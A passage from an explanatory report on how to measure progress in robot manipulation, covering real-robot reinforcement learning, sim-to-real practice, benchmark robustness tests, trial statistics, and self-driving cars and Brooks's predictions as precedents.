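The table lists what practice on real robots added in these experiments. The number of practice attempts at lacing is partly inferred from the training schedule.

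| Study | Task | Practice | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amin and colleagues | Folding T-shirts and shorts | 600 attempts | 50% more items per hour |
| Amin and colleagues | Assembling boxes | 1,200 attempts alone, 720 with corrections | Twice as many boxes per hour |
| Li and colleagues | Lacing a shoe | 673 attempts, then about 120 | From 72.7% to 83.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | Four long tasks | About 60 robot-hours, shared with four restocking tasks | From 0.79 to 0.91 |

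Practice removed about 40% of the remaining failures in lacing and 57% of the shortfall in AGIBOT's long tasks. In Xiaomi's experiment, where the exponent was about 0.3, halving the failures by adding recordings would take ten times as much data. The few hundred attempts or few dozen robot-hours spent on practice look very small by comparison. But the comparison favours practice, because these robots practised the same tasks they were tested on, while Xiaomi's extra recordings were meant to help with many tasks. All three companies also tested their own systems.

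### Whether practice carries over to other tasks

A household robot would need far too much practice if it had to master every object in every kitchen separately. Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, tested in simulation whether practice with some objects helps with others. Their robot, controlled by π0.5, initially succeeded in picking up household items about 30% of the time. It practised on between one and 144 tasks, making 200 attempts at each. The largest set covered 12 kinds of object in 12 scenes each.

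After practising a single task, the robot got worse at picking up objects it hadn't practised with, but as the number of tasks grew, it got better at this. The best method trained a critic to score movements and adjusted the VLA to produce high-scoring ones. It raised success by up to 58 percentage points in new scenes and up to 39 points with new objects. Copying the robot's own successful attempts, a common approach that requires fewer resources, helped much less.

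The robot benefited most when the new object resembled something it had practised with. Practice with spatulas, for example, seemed to help with knives and forks. But after practice on all 144 tasks, the best method overall, which changed the VLA, succeeded with wine bottles only 12% of the time, worse than before any practice. Leaving the VLA unchanged and using a critic to pick the best of 32 proposed movements succeeded 44% of the time. Changing the model brought larger gains overall, but at some risk to skills it already had.

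If each attempt took a minute, including the reset, 16 real robots could make all 28,800 attempts in 30 hours, so running the experiment outside a simulator wouldn't be prohibitively expensive. But picking things up is about the simplest manipulation task, and Korniak and colleagues deliberately chose tasks at which the robot already sometimes succeeded. They saw no such gains on unseen tasks in LIBERO, where the tasks differ much more from one another.

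### Vedder's last research problem

Vedder attributes robots' lag partly to a lack of data, calling robotics "science rich and data poor". He argues that researchers already know from language models that scale and data quality matter, but they have no internet-sized collection of robot recordings to start from. He also thinks pretraining and human corrections won't be enough, because people can't keep correcting a robot on every new task until it is reliable. Researchers therefore still need to make reinforcement learning work for robots.

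He is highly confident that the answer will be "real to sim to real". Developers would reconstruct a real scene in a simulator, let the robot practise there, and then put the improved model back on the real robot. He means a traditional simulator, which calculates forces and collisions from the laws of physics, rather than a model that has learned to predict video. Abe (2025) had already listed the approach among three research trends at that year's Conference on Robot Learning.

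Simulation would avoid most of the difficulties of practising on real robots. A computer can run thousands of copies of a kitchen, nothing wears out, and resetting a scene takes an instant. The simulator also tracks where every object is, so a program can check whether the plates are in the rack. Developers would still have to write that check for each task, and Stanford's *Sim2Real Robot Learning* warns that resets and reward calculations often limit training even with a good simulator.

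Reinforcement learning makes a simulator's inaccuracies more of a problem because it reinforces any movement that earns the reward, including those that work only because the simulated physics is wrong. The robot in the 2017 experiment learned an awkward grip on the hammer partly because the simulator didn't model friction perfectly. Vedder's robots would start from a model pretrained by imitation, which should keep their movements more sensible, but practice could still teach them to rely on errors in the simulation.

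Practice on real robots has recently worked well for some of the tasks that are hardest to simulate. These tasks are hard to simulate because they involve things that bend, such as laundry, shoelaces and cardboard, or liquids, such as tea and cocktails. A developer who wants a robot to fold shirts may therefore find it easier to have it practise on real shirts than to simulate them.

A learned simulator might handle such materials better, because nobody has to write down their physics. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) used feedback from a learned world model for reinforcement learning, then tested the result on real robots. Average success on four tasks rose from 43.4% to 75.1%, compared with 61.4% for π0.5. The largest gain was on a task with a cup, from 33.3% to 83.3%. This is a promising alternative to Vedder's traditional simulator, but a robot can still learn the wrong behavior if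 the model predicts outcomes incorrectly, as it can when a traditional simulator gets the physics wrong.

Practice on real robots also takes less time than Vedder's argument implies, at least at first. AGIBOT used 60 robot-hours for eight tasks, or 7.5 hours per task. At that rate, a single robot running non-stop could practise a thousand tasks in less than a year.

Learning from mistakes takes much longer as the robot improves, however, because it makes fewer of them. A robot that fails 10% of the time produces 30 failures in 300 attempts. One that fails 0.1% of the time needs 30,000 attempts to produce as many, or 2,500 hours at five minutes each, for one task. None of the experiments above came close to that level. Vedder's case is strongest here, since a simulator could run 30,000 attempts overnight, but Levine's objection to substitutes for real robot data also applies most here.

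Vedder's thesis supports the data view on pretraining, but it contradicts the claim that more recordings of the same kind would be enough. After pretraining, robots lack data on their own mistakes, which recordings of experts rarely contain. Reinforcement learning can supply that data, and it isn't a missing idea, because researchers have understood the basic method for decades and real robots already benefit from it. Making it practical still takes new methods, since algorithms using the same data or the same robot time produce very different results. Real-to-sim-to-real would count as a fundamental idea only if practice on real robots proved too expensive to make them dependable and simulated practice succeeded, and nobody has yet tested either enough to find out.

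## How to test a claim that robotics is slowing

To show that robotics is slowing, someone has to compare at least two gains on a fixed set of tasks. Most claims about the pace of robotics aren't based on such a comparison. It helps to ask what was measured, on which tasks and from which start date, and whether the claim is about how well robots perform, how fast they improve, or whether their gains are shrinking.

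*Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, April 2026) reports a failure rate from Stanford HAI's AI Index. A rate measured at one time can't show whether progress in robotics is speeding up or slowing down. It can also go out of date quickly, as the BEHAVIOR results did between 2025 and 2026.

A missed forecast doesn't necessarily mean that progress has slowed. In *The One Nine Thesis*, Rintamaki thought that robots could handle objects at human speed, with 90% general reliability, by the end of 2026. If they don't, he will have been too optimistic, but robots may still have improved more in 2026 than in 2025. He also admits that the tests needed to check his forecast are primitive.

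Rodney Brooks makes a better-formed claim in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. He says he has seen "no real visible progress" since 2018 towards robots that physically help elderly people or robots that carry parcels from a van into a house. He names the tasks and the start date, and his claim is about a rate. But he counts only convincing demonstrations of the whole job, so his measure can't show partial progress.

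### One scale for many kinds of task

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares rates of progress across fields by extending the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a system completes half the time, to nine existing benchmarks. Most of these report only an overall score for each model, so METR couldn't measure how success falls with task length. It assumed that the fall is about as steep as in its own software tests, where doubling the length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8, and then found the horizon that would produce each published score. For multiple-choice tests, it also allowed for lucky guesses.

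Horizons in mathematics contests, science questions and programming were mostly 50 to 200 minutes and doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer by clicking and typing were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing about as fast. METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

The only physical task with a reported trend was driving. METR used reports from Tesla owners of how far their cars drove themselves before the driver took over, and converted distance into time at 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. If failures come at a constant rate, the time a car has an even chance of driving without one is

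50% horizon = average time between failures × ln 2

If drivers take over once every 100 miles in a city, they go 200 minutes between takeovers on average, which gives a horizon of about 139 minutes. On this measure, the horizon of Tesla's system was doubling about every 20 months, or growing by half each year. A four-month doubling time, as in programming, means eightfold growth each year. Driving was improving much more slowly than programming, but its progress wasn't slowing down.

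This is weak evidence even about driving, because owners may use the system only where they trust it. It is even weaker evidence about manipulation, which requires the physical contact that driving is meant to avoid. METR's data appendix includes RLBench, a simulated manipulation test, but the article reports no trend for it.

Task length may also be the wrong scale for manipulation. METR excludes benchmarks where longer tasks are barely harder for models, as happened with questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on clips under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. For robots, length and difficulty may be even less related. DYNA's robot folded napkins for 24 hours with few errors, while GPT-6 Astra failed every attempt to insert a plug, a task that takes a person seconds. The measured time horizon for manipulation could be a day or a few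 seconds, depending on which tasks the tester picked.

Nobody has yet produced an equivalent of METR's horizons or the Epoch Capabilities Index for robots. Robocurve, a start-up, says it wants to, and has released free software that can test 40 VLAs and more than 260 language models. Anthropic has compared how well successive generations of language models supervise a VLA. The VLA lost most of its performance under earlier models but kept most of it under the best recent ones. This shows progress in the language models' supervision, not in the VLA's own skill.

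### Comparing robots without fixed tasks

Robotics lacks a common set of tasks, so *RoboArena* (2025) has volunteers at different sites run two models on the same task and say which did better. A program turns these preferences into a ranking. The first study used more than 600 paired trials of seven models, and its organisers report that the ranking was more accurate than one from conventional central testing. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* argues that such tournaments suit robotics because each trial is expensive, and that varied tasks from many people are harder to train for in advance.

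A tournament gives only relative scores. A model could earn a high rating by failing slightly less badly than its rivals or by being nearly perfect. A buyer can't tell from DreamZero's lead over π0.5, for example, how often either finishes a job.

Organisers could still use the ratings to measure progress if they kept an old model in the tournament and recorded each new leader's margin over it. They would also have to track how hard the tasks are, because volunteers may set harder ones as robots improve.

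Other projects run more standardised tests on real robots. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) introduced one from the robotics company Dexmal and Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models. *RoboColosseum* (2026) tests eight systems (five VLAs and three general AI agents) on four kinds of robot at several sites. Every site uses the same cameras and controls for a given robot. If RoboColosseum's organisers repeat the same tasks each year, they could produce the series of comparable results that robotics lacks.

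### How demonstrations mislead

Most evidence about robots still comes from their makers' videos. Rivière and Denain couldn't work out exactly how fast Skild AI's robot put earphones in their case, because the company had sped up parts of the video by different amounts. Editing can also remove failed attempts. An uncut recording at normal speed solves both problems, as long as the company also reports how many recordings it made.

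A robot may also have practised in the place where it performs. When Physical Intelligence's robot unlocked a door, it turned the key to the right angle without looking at the keyhole. Rivière and Denain took this as a sign that it had trained on that particular lock. They advise against assuming that a skill transfers unless the developer shows it. *RoboColosseum* has separate tracks for models with and without task-specific training.

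Remote control is harder to spot. Brooks (2026) wrote in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that makers of humanoids show videos of them handling objects alone, but that a person controls the robot in every live demonstration of this kind. He doesn't list the demonstrations behind this sweeping claim. But a developer can easily answer it by publishing how often a person took over, which customers also need to know.

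*What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* warns that a public benchmark loses some of its value once it is widely accepted, because people start to cheat. The unfinished evaluations at RoboArena were an early sign of this.

### Why ten trials aren't enough

Suppose a robot succeeds in 9 of 10 trials. Its success rate looks like 90%, but a less reliable robot could have been lucky. The Wilson formula, a standard way to estimate the uncertainty, gives

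interval = (p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of trials and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.9 and n = 10, this is

(0.9 + 0.192 ± 0.267) / 1.384

or about 60% to 98%. The robot might fail two times in five or one time in fifty. With 90 successes in 100 trials, the interval narrows to 83% to 94%, and with 900 in 1,000 it is 88% to 92%.

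It takes far more trials to detect a slowdown than to measure a level, because a slowdown is a difference between two gains. If a robot's success rates in three successive years are p₁, p₂ and p₃, the change in its yearly gain is p₃ − 2p₂ + p₁. With n trials a year, the standard error of that change is

√((v₁ + 4v₂ + v₃) / n)

where each v is p(1 − p) for that year. The middle year counts four times because it ends one gain and begins the next.

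If a robot's success rate rises from 10% to 30% and then to 42% in successive years, its yearly gain has fallen from 20 points to 12. With ten trials a year, the 95% margin of error on that 8-point fall is about 67 points either way. Reducing the margin to 8 points takes roughly 700 trials a year, and even then a tester would miss the slowdown about half the time.

*RoboDojo* (2026) describes one of the more thorough real-world tests, which gave each of ten models ten trials at each of 18 tasks, or 180 trials per model. That is enough to measure a model's average success rate to within about 7 percentage points and to rank the models roughly. But if the organisers repeated the test every year, the margin of error on a change in the yearly gain would be about 16 points, so they would probably miss the imaginary robot's slowdown. They also trained each model only once for each kind of robot,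 and more trials can't show whether that training run was lucky.

RoboDojo includes a useful human comparison, in which expert operators attempted the same tasks by remote control. Each had over 1,500 hours of practice, so they were unlikely to fail just for lack of it.

### High scores that don't survive small changes

The simulated tasks in LIBERO show how a test can become too familiar. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, changing one condition at a time, such as the position of the main camera or the starting pose of the robot's arm. The table gives success rates for four of the models, in per cent.

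| Model | Standard test | Camera moved | Arm starts elsewhere | Lighting changed | Instruction reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 85.8 | 81.5 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 59.1 | 71.8 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.6 | 61.0 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 73.0 | 63.3 |

π0-FAST has the lowest standard score but copes best with a moved camera. Someone who chose a model by its standard score could therefore end up with one that fails when somebody bumps the tripod.

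The models seemed fairly tolerant of reworded instructions, but in some cases this was because they largely ignored the words and did what they had learned to do in a familiar scene. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction, it did about as well as before on one group of tasks. When they told models to pick up the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell nearly to zero, and the robots tended to carry on with the original task.

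Newer models are still fragile. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tested 17 models, including three world-action models. Their success rates ranged from 63.8% to 98.5% under normal conditions. Changes made before the robot started lowered the range to 33.9% to 71.2%, and changes made during the attempt, such as moving the target, lowered it to 35.3% to 81.8%. Some models still reached for an object after the researchers had removed it.

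Changes made before a task begins test different abilities from changes made midway. LingBot-VA, a world-action model, succeeded 56.7% of the time when the target location for the object changed before the task began, but only 29.2% when it changed midway. When the camera view changed, the model succeeded 6.3% of the time if the change came before the task and 60.8% if it came midway, possibly because it had already begun the task correctly.

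Training on such changes can raise the score without making a model much more adaptable. This seems to have happened with OpenVLA-OFT+, a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on data from LIBERO-Plus. It succeeded 92.8% of the time with moved cameras in LIBERO-Plus, according to *AgenticRoboRL* (2026), while a closely related version without that training succeeded 57.9% of the time. But on the new changes in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, the two were practically equal, at 59.2% and 59.3% for changes made in advance.

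An average can hide this kind of gap. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) reports results for π0.5 on LIBERO-Pro, an earlier test of the same kind. π0.5 averaged 53.3%, but it succeeded about 96% of the time under two kinds of change and 20.8% and 0.75% of the time under two others.

These falls show how well robots perform, not how fast they improve, so they don't show that robotics is slowing. But a harder test leaves more room to see improvement. The best model that Fei and colleagues tested in 2025 averaged about 73% across their seven kinds of change. A year later, *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 80.03% for a model with no training on those changes, and the memory system that Nie and colleagues built around GPT-6 Astra reached 92.4%. On standard LIBERO, where the best scores were already near 98%, the same progress would look almost flat.

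The comparison is rough because the averages weight the changes differently and the systems differ greatly. It also gives only one gain, measured entirely in simulation.

### Self-driving cars as a precedent

For a long time, self-driving cars looked like a failure. Brooks keeps a list of twenty predictions that executives made around 2017. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true. General Motors' Cruise ran one of the first driverless taxi services, in San Francisco. One of its cars dragged a person who had just been hit by another vehicle. GM suspended the service in late 2023 and closed the company about a year later.

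Commercial service was clearly a late and crude sign of progress in driverless cars. The number of cities with a driverless taxi service stayed at zero for years. Yet METR notes that Waymo, Google's self-driving company, was already claiming thousands of miles between human interventions in 2017, long before it earned much money. Outsiders can't tell how much its cars improved over those years, because Waymo doesn't publish the data METR would need.

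Once service began, it grew quickly. Waymo operated in three American cities at the start of 2025 and five by the end of the year, and planned to reach ten in 2026. Brooks cites an estimate of about 1,800 Waymo cars in August 2025, and annualised revenue of about $350 million. Stanford HAI says autonomous vehicles have reached mass-scale deployment, with promising early safety records.

However, the service isn't quite what people forecast. Waymo's cars ask remote staff for help when they get stuck, and the company pays gig workers around $20 for jobs such as closing a door a passenger left open. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, the cars passed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights and sent staff so many requests that some cars blocked junctions while waiting for help. In May 2026, Waymo withdrew its cars from freeways after several safety incidents. Brooks objects to calling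 such cars driverless. Passengers may not care about the distinction, but remote help costs money, and he expects the rate of human intervention to decide whether the business is profitable.

Waymo improved its data, sensors, methods and engineering together, so we can't tell from its history how much credit each deserves. Its scaling study, by Baniodeh and colleagues, is evidence that data matters. Generalist has about as many hours of people handling objects as that study had of driving, but those hours have to cover many jobs instead of one.

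Tesla can collect far more driving data than Waymo because it has sold millions of cars that can record the road. It relies mainly on cameras, while Waymo also uses lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Tesla's taxi service began in Austin in 2025 with 30 cars and an employee in the front seat of each. METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead. If the amount of data decided everything, Tesla should be leading. Waymo's apparent lead may be due to its better sensors, detailed maps, remote staff or earlier start.

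The precedent gives some support to people who expect household robots to arrive after a run of missed forecasts, but it may be a favorable example because it eventually worked. Brooks also tracks flying taxis. A 2022 industry report forecast $1.5 billion of revenue for them in 2025, and he puts the actual figure at zero. An investor can't tell from missed forecasts alone whether household robots will follow the precedent or flying taxis.

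### Brooks's dated predictions

Brooks published his own predictions on 1 January 2018 and has reviewed them every year since. Most say that something will happen "no earlier than" a given date. The table lists some of his predictions about robots and how he had assessed them by mid-2026.

| Prediction | No earlier than | Position by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere in part of a major US city | 2032 | Waymo comes close in San Francisco, with remote help |
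| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 largest US cities | 2028 | Ten cities planned by the end of 2026 |
| Laboratory demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any US home | 2026 | None |
| Laboratory demonstration of a robot carrying a parcel from a van into a house | 2025 | None |
| A robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | 2028 | No dependable demonstration of even one kind |
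| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 | Slow progress, though suction grippers have improved |

This is a good record, especially since many readers in 2018 thought he was too pessimistic. His one clear miss in the table is the first taxi service, which arrived about eight years before his date if we ignore the remote help. But a "no earlier than" prediction fails only if something happens too soon, so a person who chose distant dates for everything would nearly always be right. His record is better evidence that other people's forecasts were too optimistic than that robotics has slowed.

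His newer prediction is even harder to test. He expects the dexterity of robots in real use to "remain pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, but adds that it may improve markedly before then, so either a boom or a stall would fit. Benjie Holson took more of a risk with his Olympic events for humanoids, because anyone could see whether a robot had turned a key. After robots had met the challenge, he told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what they could do with cameras and simple grippers. He had expected turning a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force, but Physical Intelligence's robots did both without one.

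### Changing one thing at a time

If a fixed test showed that progress in robotics was slowing, the best way to find out why would be to change one of the data, the method and the hardware and keep the other two the same.

*AgenticRoboRL* comes fairly close to this. It used a language model to plan tasks and a VLA to carry them out, and trained only the planner. Success on LIBERO-Plus rose from 19.2% to 66.7% with fine-tuning, and to 72.2% with reinforcement learning. The VLA and the simulated robot stayed the same throughout, so many of the original failures must have come from the planning. But even this experiment changed two things, because the planner got new examples as well as a new training method.

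Hardware is the hardest to change alone, because recordings made with one hand may not suit another. An experimenter can avoid this by recording everything with the better hand and training two models, one without the touch readings. *The Curse of Precision* did much the same with a wrist camera. To test the engineering, an experimenter can keep the model and robot fixed while engineers improve the calibration, the controls and how the robot recovers from mistakes. The experimenter should also record how much work this took, as Domae and colleagues recommend.

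The table lists what we should expect under each explanation. The answer may differ between tasks, so a test on towels can't settle the question for plugs.

| Main limit | More varied data only | Better method only | Better hands or sensors only | More engineering only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Failures keep falling to a useful level at a feasible cost | The robot needs somewhat less data | Little gain on tasks that operators can already do | Gains mostly at the site where engineers did the work |
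| A missing idea | Failures level off, or fall too slowly to be affordable | Failures level off lower, or fall much faster as data grows | Little gain, even when the new readings contain what the robot needs | Gains that don't carry over to new tasks |
| Hands or sensors | Failures level off on tasks that need fine contact | Failures level off at about the same rate | Failures on those tasks drop, and operators improve too | Small gains, unless engineers find a way round the missing sense |
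| Engineering | Laboratory scores rise, but robots still stop often at work | Laboratory scores rise, but robots still stop often at work | Little gain until engineers adapt the controls | The same model becomes dependable at work |
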